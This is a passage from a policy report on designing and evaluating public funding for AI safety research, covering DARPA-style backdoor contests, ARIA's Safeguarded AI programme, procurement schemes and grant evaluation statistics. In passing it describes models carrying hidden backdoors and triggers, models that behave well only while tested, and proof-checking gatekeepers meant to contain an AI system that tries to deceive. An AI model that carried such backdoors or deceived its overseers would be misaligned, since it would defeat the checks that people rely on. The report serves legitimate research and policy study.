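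| Showing that a model has the goals its designers intended | Models trained to pursue a known wrong goal, but no reliable example of the right one | Nothing that experts would all accept | A model may behave well only while people are testing it |

Organisers can't copy DARPA's formula unchanged, even for the more suitable problems. In a contest where 35 of 50 models contain backdoors, an entrant that labels all 50 as dangerous is right 70% of the time and loses less than 1% of its points under DARPA's multiplier. Organisers should therefore require entrants to identify each backdoor's trigger as well as label the model.

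The AI Cyber Challenge had a small version of this problem. Eight of the 13 code warnings that teams had to judge were correct, so a system that called all of them correct would have got eight right. The university team Shellphish, which asked an AI model to judge each warning, got nine.

A backdoor contest could also test repairs the way DARPA tested patches. Teams would submit repaired models, and the organisers would test each model against every trigger that any team had found. They would also need to check that the models still did their normal work, because a model that refused every request would pass the trigger tests.

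The hardest part to copy is the test on naturally occurring flaws. Ordinary software has many undiscovered flaws, so DARPA could check whether systems trained to find planted flaws also found natural ones. Researchers have few confirmed examples of AI models that developed a hidden harmful goal by themselves. A detector might find all 35 planted backdoors and still be useless against these hidden goals, which are the danger that worries researchers most.

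### When judges have to assess ideas

The Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, ran a competition for ideas in early 2022. It offered up to $50,000 for a way to make an AI model report the information it has learned, even when a misleading answer would satisfy the people training it. Entrants described a training method, and the judges tried to think of a situation in which it would fail. None of the 197 proposals solved the problem, but the centre awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

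This was a cheap way to collect ideas from many people, and looking for counterexamples tests a proposal more rigorously than asking whether it sounds promising. But a method could survive either because it was sound or because the judges had not yet thought of a counterexample. In practice, the centre paid for promising partial work, as a grant panel does, but only after entrants had done it at their own expense. That is reasonable for a few weeks of thinking but would be a poor way to fund a two-year project.

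The Inverse Scaling Prize, which a group of AI researchers launched later that year, had a measurable goal. It offered $250,000 in total for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, since such tasks might reveal problems that would grow as AI improved. The judges also considered how important and surprising each task was. They awarded 11 third prizes, but no first or second prizes. Google researchers then tried the 11 winning tasks on a larger model and found that performance kept getting worse on only four, although the original results were correct for the models of the time. Anyone running a safety prize that depends on current models should set aside money to repeat the tests on later ones.

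### When teams pursue the score

A contest judged only on numerical scores has different weaknesses. In 2015 the organisers of ImageNet, an image recognition contest, found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used about 30 accounts to submit at least 200 sets of answers in six months, although the rules allowed only two a week. The team learned a little more about the hidden test from each submission, so it could improve its score without getting much better at recognising new images. The organisers banned the team for a year.

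DARPA made this hard by using separate challenges for the trial rounds and scoring each team in a single final run. An AI safety contest needs the same separation, and it should also keep some test models secret after the final.

Teams can also follow the rules and build something the organiser does not want. Netflix never used the full system that won its film recommendation prize, because it decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. The score left out the cost and difficulty of running the system, much as the AI Cyber Challenge's score left out whether a system could run outside the contest's cloud service. A funder should try to include these factors in the score, or at least set limits on them. A backdoor detector that takes a week and $100,000 to check one model should not beat a slightly less accurate one that takes an hour.

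### Britain's new fund and prize

Britain announced two schemes in October 2026 with similar names but different purposes. HM Treasury describes one as a £25 million "challenge fund" to support British AI and cyber security innovators. It is part of a £60 million National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives the fund's full name as the AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund. The name and the promise to "support" innovators suggest a grant scheme, although the Treasury does not explain in its statement how the government will choose or pay recipients.

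The other scheme is a £15 million AI Challenge Prize. The Treasury says it will "reward" AI that fixes common problems, starting with health, so it does appear to be a prize, but not one for AI safety research. A company could win by reducing hospital waiting times without making AI systems safer.

The word "competition" also does not reliably show how the government pays. Another government announcement, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, covers work from patient care to national security and appears to describe a way of buying research rather than a prize.

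The £25 million fund could still use parts of DARPA's method. If it divided its money in the same proportions, it would spend £5.9 million on helping small companies start, £11.9 million on teams that passed a first test, and £7.2 million on the winners of a final. Most of the money would support work in progress, as in a grant scheme, but the final would let the government compare the tools on the same problems.

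The fund should probably set a different task from DARPA's, because general models already find software flaws well, while maintainers still have to check the patches and infrastructure companies are slow to use the tools. It could hold its final on a copy of a hospital's or water company's network and ask teams to repair flaws without interrupting the service. It could then hold back part of each prize until a real hospital or water company had used the team's tool for six months.

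## Contracting in stages and buying research

A government that announces a prize has to keep the same goal until the final, even if ordinary AI models reach it first. Under a staged contract, the government can stop between phases, which can make a project worth funding when it otherwise wouldn't be.

Suppose a project costs £18 million and has a 30% chance of producing something worth £40 million. The expected benefit is £12 million, so the government should turn the project down. But suppose a £1 million first stage would show whether the approach is promising. There is a 40% chance that it is, in which case the full project would have a 75% chance of success. Otherwise the project would fail. The overall chance of success is still 30%, but the government now pays the £18 million only when it can expect £30 million of benefit. The staged version has an expected net benefit of 0.4 × (£30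 million − £18 million) − £1 million, or £3.8 million.

ARIA planned its Safeguarded AI programme in stages, and in 2025 it stopped the largest single award before the expensive stage began.

### What Safeguarded AI set out to do

The £59 million programme, which started in 2024, aimed to let people use powerful AI in places like power grids without having to trust it. Engineers, with AI assistants, would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise safety requirement, such as keeping the chance of a blackout on any given day below one in a million. A powerful AI system, sealed off from the outside world, would then design a controller for the grid and write a proof that the controller meets the requirement. A small, separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller.

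The method relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An AI system may need millions of attempts to find a proof, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The checker would reject a faulty proof even from an AI system that was trying to deceive people. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for proposals, uses the word "gatekeeper" for this arrangement. The plan also included a backup controller, less efficient but safe in more situations, which would take over if a check failed.

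The guarantee is only as reliable as the model. If the model leaves out the fact that power lines sag in a heatwave, a controller could pass every check and still cause a blackout.

### Dividing the goal into parts

David Dalrymple, the software engineer who designed the programme and became its first director, divided the work into three "technical areas".

| Technical area | Original job | Kinds of team | After the change of course |
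|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Build the mathematical language, software and interfaces for writing models and checking proofs, and study who should decide which risks are acceptable | Mostly university researchers, with some small non-profits and independent researchers | Renamed "Tooling", with £18 million more |
| Machine learning | Adapt leading AI models to write models of the world, find proofs and train controllers | One non-profit, with £18 million | Cancelled |
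| Applications | Try the method in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Research teams with knowledge of an industry | Widened to include cybersecurity |

ARIA distributed its money differently in each area, and for the mathematical theory it funded many small teams at once. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18, led from universities such as Edinburgh, Oxford and York, from small non-profits, and in two cases by independent researchers. All of them worked towards a single definition of the programme's mathematical language, so ARIA could try rival approaches and keep what fitted together. At least seven had closed by September 2026, although they may simply have finished on time.

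For applications, ARIA planned to start with several industries, narrow them to between two and four in July 2026, and then pay for usable products in the remaining industries. One of the early teams, featured on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, studied pharmaceutical supply chains.

ARIA narrowed the field most sharply in machine learning. In spring 2025 it offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, each with one or two people working for three and a half months, to produce a research plan and a design for the organisation that would carry it out. ARIA would then choose one organisation for the £18 million. It said the first stage would allow more teams to afford to write a thoughtful proposal and make the large award less risky. It also kept the right to share one team's general ideas about governance with the others, so that good ideas from losing bids could still be used. Teams that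 had not won first-stage money could still enter the second stage, and ARIA warned all teams that it might not fund any of them.

### The terms of the £18 million award

The second stage opened on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for that stage, required the winner to be a non-profit based in Britain. Companies and universities could not hold the award themselves because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards, but they could set up a separate non-profit with its own board. The work would run from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

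Applicants proposed their own technical milestones. The winner would agree these with ARIA at the start, then report briefly on progress and costs every quarter. Applicants also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on winning. ARIA was choosing who should control a potentially dangerous technology as well as who could build it. Applications were 30 to 50 pages long, with up to 40 pages on the organisation and only ten on the technical plan.

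ARIA asked applicants to propose their own rules on intellectual property and to explain how they would stop inventions from leaving the organisation's control, for instance through a sale or an exclusive licence. This made sense for research that might have to stay secret, but it made bids harder to compare and left ARIA to negotiate the most important terms with an applicant it had already chosen.

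The technical question that turned out to matter most required applicants to measure what off-the-shelf AI tools could already do, then predict how much general progress in AI would improve the results by the end of 2027. This mattered because the £18 million would buy very little if general models were going to do most of the work anyway.

### The change of course

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, describes how the decision came about. Dalrymple had come to think that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon arrive "by default". The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, had also exceeded expectations.

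Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. Dalrymple had not realised that ARIA could still cancel the selection until the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed to stop it during a call soon afterwards.

ARIA moved the £18 million, about 31% of the programme's budget, into tooling. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, gives a second reason for the new direction. ARIA had originally hoped to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. Timely international agreement on that now looked less likely, so the programme turned to making society harder to attack.

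The thesis addresses the new problem that AI systems write software much faster than anyone can verify it. Ammann wants tools that let large numbers of AI agents write proofs together. Their shared database would accept a new result only with a valid proof, and agents could explore different approaches on their own copies without waiting for each other. People would concentrate on the requirements, because a proof doesn't protect anyone if the requirement is wrong. Tools from this part of the programme are open source or under a permissive licence by default, while applications can be commercial. The programme still ends in December 2027.

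The cancellation also created problems for the software platform. Under the 2025 timetable, the machine learning organisation would have approved the platform's plans in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of its code in 2027. ARIA can approve the plans itself, but the code needs a maintainer who will still be there after the programme ends. Ammann lists future maintenance of the tools among the open questions.

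### Was it right to stop?

The main argument for stopping is additionality, meaning the research that happens only because of the funding. AI companies were spending far more than ARIA ever could on making their models better at mathematics and programming, and an £18 million team would have competed with them. Proof-checking tools, by contrast, become more useful as models improve. ARIA also expects companies to train future models on its open-source tools, which would make the models better at writing proofs and the tools more useful still.

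But ARIA had also wanted the £18 million to pay for a secure non-profit laboratory, with a board whose only duty was to the public, to hold technology that could do harm in the wrong hands. A better model from OpenAI or Anthropic does not replace such a laboratory. The revised programme no longer pays for one, though it still pays for research on how institutions should govern these tools. Dalrymple explains why the technical research lost its value but says little about the laboratory that was supposed to house it.

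Stopping the competition late was hard on applicants. ARIA's first stage suggests that a good proposal took three and a half to seven months of one person's time, or roughly £30,000 to £60,000 at £400 a day. If five teams without first-stage money had nearly finished, they lost £150,000 to £300,000 between them, less than 2% of the award. They also lost goodwill with the donors who had promised £3.6 million and the scientists they had persuaded to join. But letting the competition continue would probably have been worse for them, because they would have waited until at least November to learn that nobody had won.

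ARIA could have avoided much of this by asking the same question in June. Dalrymple describes a trend over the previous 12 months, and most of it was visible before the call opened. A funder can also reduce the harm to applicants by paying a cancellation fee. If ARIA had promised £30,000 to each team with a nearly complete application, ten such teams would have cost it £300,000, or 1.7% of the money it saved.

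ARIA based its forecast on several models rather than one impressive release, which is some reassurance that it wasn't just reacting to the news. But the METR measurements mainly covered software, and ability in software may not carry over to modelling a power grid. Later evidence supports this doubt. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's cybersecurity call, cites a test in which ordinary AI models had to write programs with machine-checked proofs. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, but on only 27% in Lean, a more general language for mathematical proofs. The forecast seems most reliable for software, which ARIA has since made the programme's first application.

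The new plan could also go out of date if models improve quickly enough to build better proof tools by themselves. ARIA had allocated all of its money for tooling by May 2026, so a second change of plan would be much harder to fund.

### Eight weeks at a time

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million, equal to about a third of the programme's budget, for software that can withstand attack. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build components such as a provably secure login system for servers. One "red team" would get £2–3 million to attack the components.

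The work runs in eight-week cycles. Blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target, which ARIA must approve. If a new model makes a target easy, the team can move to a harder one within two months, whereas the £18 million award would have run for two years.

Six weeks is very little time for this kind of work. ARIA notes that it took people about 27 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system core of 9,300 lines of code. Four people working for six weeks provide less than half a person-year, so a team could match seL4 in one cycle only if AI made the work nearly 60 times faster. Teams can start smaller and build on earlier cycles, but the schedule may lead them to choose targets that fit into six weeks. ARIA expects them to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. There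 is time for about seven cycles by November 2027, so computing could cost £1.4 million, nearly half of a typical grant.

The red team is there because a proof covers only what the builders thought to specify. It can watch the blue teams' work throughout the build, which gives it a better chance than an outsider of finding gaps. No organisation can be on both the red team and a blue team.

ARIA gives the blue teams research grants because nobody knows which systems AI can help to verify. It hires the red team under a service contract, with deliverables, acceptance tests and payments tied to each cycle, because it can describe that job in advance.

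The intellectual property terms are also more definite than those of the cancelled award. Teams own the software they build but must publish their specifications and proofs so that others can check them. If a team takes no steps towards using or selling its system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the system openly.

### The programme in late 2026

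Ammann is now programme director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page listed the cybersecurity call as open but gave no date for the next quarterly review. In May, ARIA had expected to review late applications about once a month. ARIA had also not announced the first winners, whose projects were due to start three months earlier.

A team that starts in January 2027 can complete only five cycles before the programme's cybersecurity work ends that November. ARIA may open another call for applications in 2027, but teams funded through it would have even less time unless the government extended the programme. It is therefore too early to tell whether spending the £18 million on tooling did more good than spending it on a new laboratory would have. The case does show that a public funder can cancel its largest award within days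 if its managers have the authority and are willing to use it.

### Buying from start-ups

A government that can describe what it needs may do better to buy it. Britain's largest new scheme of this kind is the R&D Procurement Scheme, launched on 31 August 2026 by Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies. The scheme has up to £100 million for contracts with start-ups and other small or medium-sized companies registered in Britain. In the spring, Stotles' *Request for Information* put its planned value at £80 million.

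Most contracts should be worth £1–3 million, although they can range from £250,000 to £10 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). At £2 million each, the scheme's budget would pay for 50 contracts. The scheme is for technology that has moved beyond early research but still needs testing in real conditions. Sovereign AI's staff, government departments and independent experts assess the bids.

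Only one of the first four challenges is mainly about AI safety. The other three are about using AI in the National Health Service, using AI in military operations, and making computing more efficient.

The safety challenge, which Sovereign AI runs with the National Cyber Security Centre, is about AI agents. An organisation's head of security might have to decide whether an agent can be trusted to read staff email and pay invoices. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks for a method, preferably automated, of judging the risks of a particular agent in a particular setting. Companies can also propose monitoring and controls to reduce those risks. Sovereign AI has not set aside a fixed share of the £100 million for the safety challenge. An equal split between the four challenges would give it £25 million, but more challenges are planned.

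Two of the scheme's terms should help small companies. It requires no minimum turnover or cash reserve, and Sovereign AI may pay upfront where a company has a genuine cash-flow problem. If a start-up won a one-year, £2 million contract and the government paid each quarter's costs a month after the quarter ended, the start-up would have to find about £667,000 before the first payment arrived. An advance of £500,000, which the government could recover from the final payment, would reduce this to about £167,000. But companies have to ask for the advance, and one that cannot be sure of getting it may decide not to bid.

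Companies also keep the intellectual property they create, which gives them a reason to turn a pilot into a product. *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* presents this ownership as a way to build larger British businesses. But private ownership of safety tools can limit their adoption. Sovereign AI prefers, but does not require, solutions that support wide adoption, such as those built on open-source frameworks. It could follow ARIA's cybersecurity terms by letting companies own the software while publishing the evidence that it works.

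Sovereign AI is also an investor, which creates a conflict of interest. A £3 million government contract can considerably raise a start-up's value, so the unit could profit by awarding contracts to companies it holds shares in. It should leave award decisions to the departments and outside experts.

The government can buy some research without setting up a new scheme. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records a contract that AISI made in July 2025 through an existing government purchasing system for AI suppliers, with a weighting of only 20 for price. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* records a four-year contract, worth £10.5 million before tax, that the government signed in January 2026 with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory will develop better ways to measure the performance of AI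 systems, especially highly capable ones. At about £2.6 million a year, this contract resembles steady funding for a laboratory more than the purchase of a finished product.

### The European AI Office's tender

The European AI Office needs technical evidence to use its powers under the EU's AI Act, which let it evaluate general-purpose AI models and require their developers to reduce serious risks. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported. Bids closed on 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology.

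The tender had six lots, which companies could win separately:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. cyberattacks
3. loss of human control
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI
6. software and computing support for testing AI agents

The first lot was worth €1.8 million and the second €2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on a forum about effective philanthropy. That left about €5.3 million of the €9.08 million maximum for the other four lots.

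For each of the first five lots, the contractor holds workshops to identify how a model could cause harm and what level of ability would be worrying. It then builds tests, adapts public ones, writes a standard procedure for using them, and briefs the AI Office on new developments. The office can also order larger studies, such as an experiment to measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

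The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice requires the new tests to be private to the Commission. This is a good reason to buy them instead of giving a grant, since researchers with a grant usually want to publish, and developers could then train their models on the published tests. But outside scientists cannot check a secret test for mistakes, so the office could let a few independent experts inspect each one under a confidentiality agreement.

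FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the first lot. SecureBio, which will develop the biological tests, announced the award in February 2026, more than five months after bids closed. It named SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights among the other members (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, and several partners won work on sociotechnical risks. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI.

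SecureBio also has a contract for biological tests with the American government's AI centre. Sharing a supplier makes sense in a field with few specialists, and the second customer benefits from what the supplier learned with the first. But if SecureBio overlooks a danger, both governments may miss it. They could reduce that risk by occasionally paying a different group to look for dangers the tests leave out.

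### Writing milestones and stopping rules

ARIA's experience suggests a procedure for any staged contract in a field that moves this fast.

1. Before the call opens, measure what the best general AI models can already do on the problem.
2. Give each stage a result that someone outside the team can check.
3. Write down the score a team needs to continue, the date of the decision and the person who will make it.
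4. Repeat the first measurement with the newest models before each decision, and stop if the teams no longer have a worthwhile lead.
5. Let the person in charge override the rule, but only with published reasons.
6. Agree in advance on what teams receive and publish if the programme stops.

In this invented example, a government wants software that monitors an AI agent working on a hospital's computers and blocks harmful actions. It sets aside £4.2 million, including £200,000 in case it has to close the programme early.

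| Stage | Teams | Money per team | Length | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and first test | 4 | £150,000 | 3 months | Among the best two, and at least 10 points ahead of the best general model |
| Working prototype | 2 | £700,000 | 6 months | The best team, catching at least 90% of harmful sessions and still 10 points ahead |
| Hospital trial | 1 | £2 million | 9 months | |

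An independent tester records 1,000 sessions of agents at work, including 100 in which the agent does something harmful, and keeps the recordings secret. A monitor may raise a false alarm in at most nine of the 900 harmless sessions, because hospital staff would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Before the call opens, the best general model catches 60 of the 100 harmful sessions.

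After three months, a newer general model catches 65. The four teams catch 82, 78, 70 and 61. The first two teams are more than 10 points ahead of the model, so they continue. The tester then replaces the sessions with new ones of similar difficulty.

Six months later the teams catch 91 and 84 of the 100 harmful sessions, but the latest general model catches 86. The better team has reached its 90% target, and under an ordinary milestone it would now receive £2 million. But it leads the general model by only five points, less than the required margin of 10, so under its rule the government stops. The government set the margin at 10 because, with 100 harmful sessions, luck alone could easily shift the gap by four or five points. With 500, luck would matter about half as much and the government could use a smaller margin.

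The director might still have a reason to continue. The team's monitor could be much cheaper to run than the general model, or could work without sending patients' records to an AI developer. If so, the director publishes that reason and sets a new condition that tests it, such as a maximum cost per session.

Otherwise the government ends the programme after spending £2.2 million. Each of the last two teams gets £100,000 to publish its methods and give its staff time to find other work. The remaining £2 million can pay for a hospital trial of the general model, which nobody thought was good enough nine months earlier.

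## Judging whether the funding worked

If a government buys a monitor for a hospital's AI agents, it can count the harmful sessions the monitor catches. It has no equivalent test after paying for 60 alignment projects, because most of them aim to produce knowledge whose value may not be clear for years. It can count other results in the meantime, but each of these measures can mislead.

### What a funder can count

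Papers and tools are the easiest results to count and also the easiest to inflate, since a team can turn one finding into three papers. Evidence that people use them is more informative. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's testing tools. Learning a new tool takes time, so this suggests that the tools are useful, though not that any AI model became safer.

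Use by AI developers or regulators comes closer to the purpose of the research. If a developer changes how it trains a model because of a funded paper, the paper has clearly had an effect, but the developer has little reason to say where the idea came from. Counts of problems found are hard to interpret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That is a good result for AISI's own testers, but if the number doubled next year, either the testers could have improved or the models could have got worse.

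A funder can also count the people it has drawn into the field, for example by checking how many grant holders still work on AI safety two years later. This count would include a physicist who continued the same research as before but relabelled it as alignment. Comparing grant holders' papers from before and after the grant would reveal some of these cases.

A partnership that outlasts its grant is a better sign, because both sides are then paying for it themselves. If a university and a hospital still test AI tools together a year after their grant ended, they probably both find it worthwhile. They may also be continuing so that they can apply for the next grant.

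None of these counts measures additionality, the research that would not have happened without the funding. AISI asks Challenge Fund applicants for such research, but every applicant has a reason to promise it. Suppose a £27 million fund supports 60 teams and 45 of them produce something useful. The apparent cost is £600,000 per useful result. But if 40 of those 45 teams would have succeeded without the grant, the fund has added only five results, at £5.4 million each.

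### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

A funder can estimate what a funded team would have done without its grant by looking at similar teams that just missed one. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used this approach to study US Department of Energy research grants to small companies. Howell and colleagues later used the same method to study Air Force awards from the same federal scheme.

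The department ran many narrow competitions, on subjects such as solar-powered desalination. Officials ranked the applicants in each, partly using expert reviews, and a separate office then decided how many would win. The officials did not know where the cut-off would fall, so they could not easily push a favourite just above it. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should therefore have been similar, and Howell checked that they were. Economists call a comparison between applicants just above and just below a cut-off a regression discontinuity design.

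A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners, far too few to study alone, so Howell combined hundreds of competitions held between 1995 and 2013. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), a report to the department, extends the study and uses 5,021 ranked applications from 428 competitions for its results on patents. The first two rows of the table come from *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), a working version of the study, and the others come from the 2019 report.

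| Outcome | Effect of a first grant of up to $150,000 |
|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital investment | from 10% to 19% |
| Chance of earning any revenue | from 52% to 63% |
| Patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them | up about 250% |
| Number of employees | up about 19% |
| Amount of revenue | up about 15% |
| Average wages | up about 11% |

Companies that did well could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. The second grant doubled their citation-weighted patents, a much smaller effect per dollar than the first, and had no detectable effect on jobs, revenue or wages. There were too few applicants to compare companies near the cut-off, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers. That method tends to overstate a grant's effect, because winners are often stronger to begin with, which makes the weak result more striking. In the 2014 version, Howell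 suggests moving money from large, late grants to a greater number of small, early ones.

That advice may not apply directly to alignment research. The small grants seem to have worked because they paid for prototypes that convinced investors, and a mathematician working on alignment theory has no prototype to build or investors to convince. The case for funding safety research also rests on its benefits to people other than the grant recipients, but Howell mainly measured benefits to the companies. The data did not show whether anyone used the new energy technologies.

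Howell also found that an applicant's rank did not predict its later success. But in *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital* (2017), a study of 87 start-up competitions, Howell found that judges' rankings strongly predicted success. A funder therefore has to check whether its own reviewers' rankings of alignment proposals predict success. If they don't, much of the effort that panels spend on ordering the best bids is wasted.

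Results also differ between places. *The causal effects of R&D grants*, a set of slides on this research, contrasts Howell's positive findings with a study of one limited area that found no effect. Research using the same method has since found substantial benefits from the EU's grants to small companies.

### What 101 finalists could show

The Alignment Project's first round, with 60 winners and 41 rejected finalists, could in principle support a similar comparison. Suppose that after two years an independent panel judges whether each team has produced useful alignment research, and that about half have. The smallest difference between the two groups that the comparison would reliably detect is

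(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/60 + 1/41)) ≈ 0.28,

or 28 percentage points. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing an effect that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The grants would have to produce a gap as wide as 64% against 36% before AISI could count on seeing it.

Few grants are likely to make that much difference. If the true effect were 15 points, which would be a good result, the comparison would detect it only about one time in three. It would miss an effect of nine points, the size of Howell's venture capital result, about six times in seven. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the grants had worked, although a minister looking for savings might read it as proof that they had not.

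Even 28 points is optimistic, because the formula is based on the two groups differing only in the grant. The best winners were presumably stronger than the worst losers from the start. If AISI compared only the 20 finalists nearest the funding cutoff on each side, the groups would be more alike, but the smallest detectable difference would rise to 44 points.

The comparison would also leave out part of what AISI provided. All 101 teams spent four weeks improving their proposals with an AISI researcher, which may have helped rejected teams that later succeeded. If a foundation funded a rejected team, the comparison would correctly show that AISI's money would have made less difference to that team, but it would miss the other project that the foundation could no longer afford.

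### Pooling, following and drawing lots

Evaluators can detect smaller effects by combining several rounds. The table uses the same assumptions as the formula and compares winners only with rejected finalists from their own round. Its second row adds the Systemic AI Safety Grants, AISI's first grant scheme, which funded 20 of 82 shortlisted proposals.

| Rounds combined | Smallest difference reliably detected |
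|---|---|
| The Alignment Project's first round | 28 points |
| That round and the Systemic AI Safety Grants | 22 points |
| Four rounds the size of the Alignment Project's | 14 points |
| Eight rounds that size | 10 points |

The Alignment Project has held only one round, so AISI can learn little from its own data about whether the funding worked. Several funders could pool their results if they all kept their panels' scores and recorded the same few outcomes. The pooled result would be an average, however, so a figure of 10 points could hide a large benefit for economists new to the field and none for established laboratories.

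Any such study has to follow the applicants who lost, which funders rarely do. Surveys can overstate how many teams stay in the field, because people who have left are less likely to reply. Suppose 25 of the 41 rejected teams answer and 20 of them still work on alignment. That is 80% of those who replied, but if the other 16 teams have all moved on, the true figure is 49%. Howell avoided this problem by using patent and census records instead of asking the companies. An evaluator of alignment grants could search published papers and staff pages.

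The evaluator also needs the names and scores of rejected applicants. The Department of Energy keeps these secret, and Howell had to become an unpaid employee of the department to use them. AISI could make a similar arrangement with a university economist, and could use the application form to ask applicants for consent to share their data.

Choosing some grant winners by lottery gives cleaner evidence. For example, a panel with 101 finalists might agree that 40 clearly deserve money and 21 clearly do not. If it cannot separate the other 40, it could pick 20 of them at random. Only chance would then separate the 20 winners from the 20 losers, so evaluators could compare them without assuming that the panel's ranking was fair or accurate. A single lottery of this size could still detect only differences of 44 points or more, so the funder would have to repeat it for years.

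A panel that separates 40 near-equal proposals by tiny differences in score is relying on luck, as a lottery does, but learns nothing from it. Ministers may still dislike telling researchers that they lost a draw. In its answers to applicants, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* reserved the right to use "partial randomisation" when choosing the shortlist. The institute did not mention a lottery when it announced the winners.

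### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

These grants, for research on protecting society from AI's effects, are AISI's oldest, so they are the best place to look for results from British funding. The UK government announced up to £8.5 million for them in May 2024, in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, and said the most promising proposals would become longer-term projects and could receive more money.

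The first phase opened that October. It was worth £4 million, and the rest of the money would follow "as further phases are launched", according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, an expert panel assessed it, and AISI chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000 each.

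The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists the winners. A team at the University of Nottingham set out to design a way to investigate and learn from AI accidents. The company Newtons Tree worked on supervising language models in clinics. The Alan Turing Institute studied how AI-generated falsehoods could cause public disorder after a security incident. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, examined AI in hazardous industries.

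| What the government or AISI said | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grants of up to £8.5 million in total | 20 grants, worth at most £4 million |
| Further phases to follow the first | AISI's grants page listed no second phase |
| "Crucial insights" from the projects within 12 months | The page still described the projects as in progress and listed no results |

AISI may have neglected the page, and the teams may have published good work that it does not mention. AISI's terms required them to make every reasonable effort to share their findings and to release any software under an open-source licence, so their results ought to be public. But anyone who wants to know what the £4 million produced has to search for 20 projects one at a time. AISI could easily fix this by publishing a list of links.

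Some of the projects would be fairly easy to judge. The Health and Safety Executive can say whether its study changed its guidance or inspections, and Newtons Tree can say how many clinics use its method. The University of Oxford's project on how AI should choose between options that are neither better nor worse than each other is harder to judge, because the research may take years to influence anyone.

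The AI Safety Institute (AISI) set criteria for the programme as a whole. It told applicants that the main criteria for success in the first phase included "identifying promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2" and a shared understanding of the subject among the teams and beyond. Without a second phase, nobody can tell whether the first criterion has been met in any useful sense. It would be worth knowing whether the seed grants revealed several promising directions that AISI then left unfunded, or showed that none deserved more money.

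The second criterion, a shared understanding, was bound to be difficult to measure. AISI planned regular meetings at which the teams would present their work, but attendance does not show that people agree. AISI could have asked every team to rank the same 20 threats at the start and the end. If the rankings had moved closer together, that would have been some evidence of a shared understanding.

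There appears to be no official evaluation of the programme or public explanation of what happened to the remaining £4.5 million. AISI may have spent it on its later grant schemes. Its priorities had also changed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. One of the projects set out to develop safety training for union members, which is an odd fit for a security institute. However, AISI announced all 20 awards under its new name, so the change did not stop it from supporting such work at first.

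No government seems to have published an evaluation of a grant programme for AI safety research. The first awards from the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe machine learning are now three years old, so the foundation could begin an evaluation by comparing the winners with the applicants it narrowly rejected. For now, the closest foreign evidence comes from studies of grants to small companies, including the Air Force study, which Howell and colleagues describe as the first causal evaluation of a defence research programme. The Pentagon also went a long time without such an evaluation, so AISI's omission is hardly unusual.

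### Does measurement make research timid?

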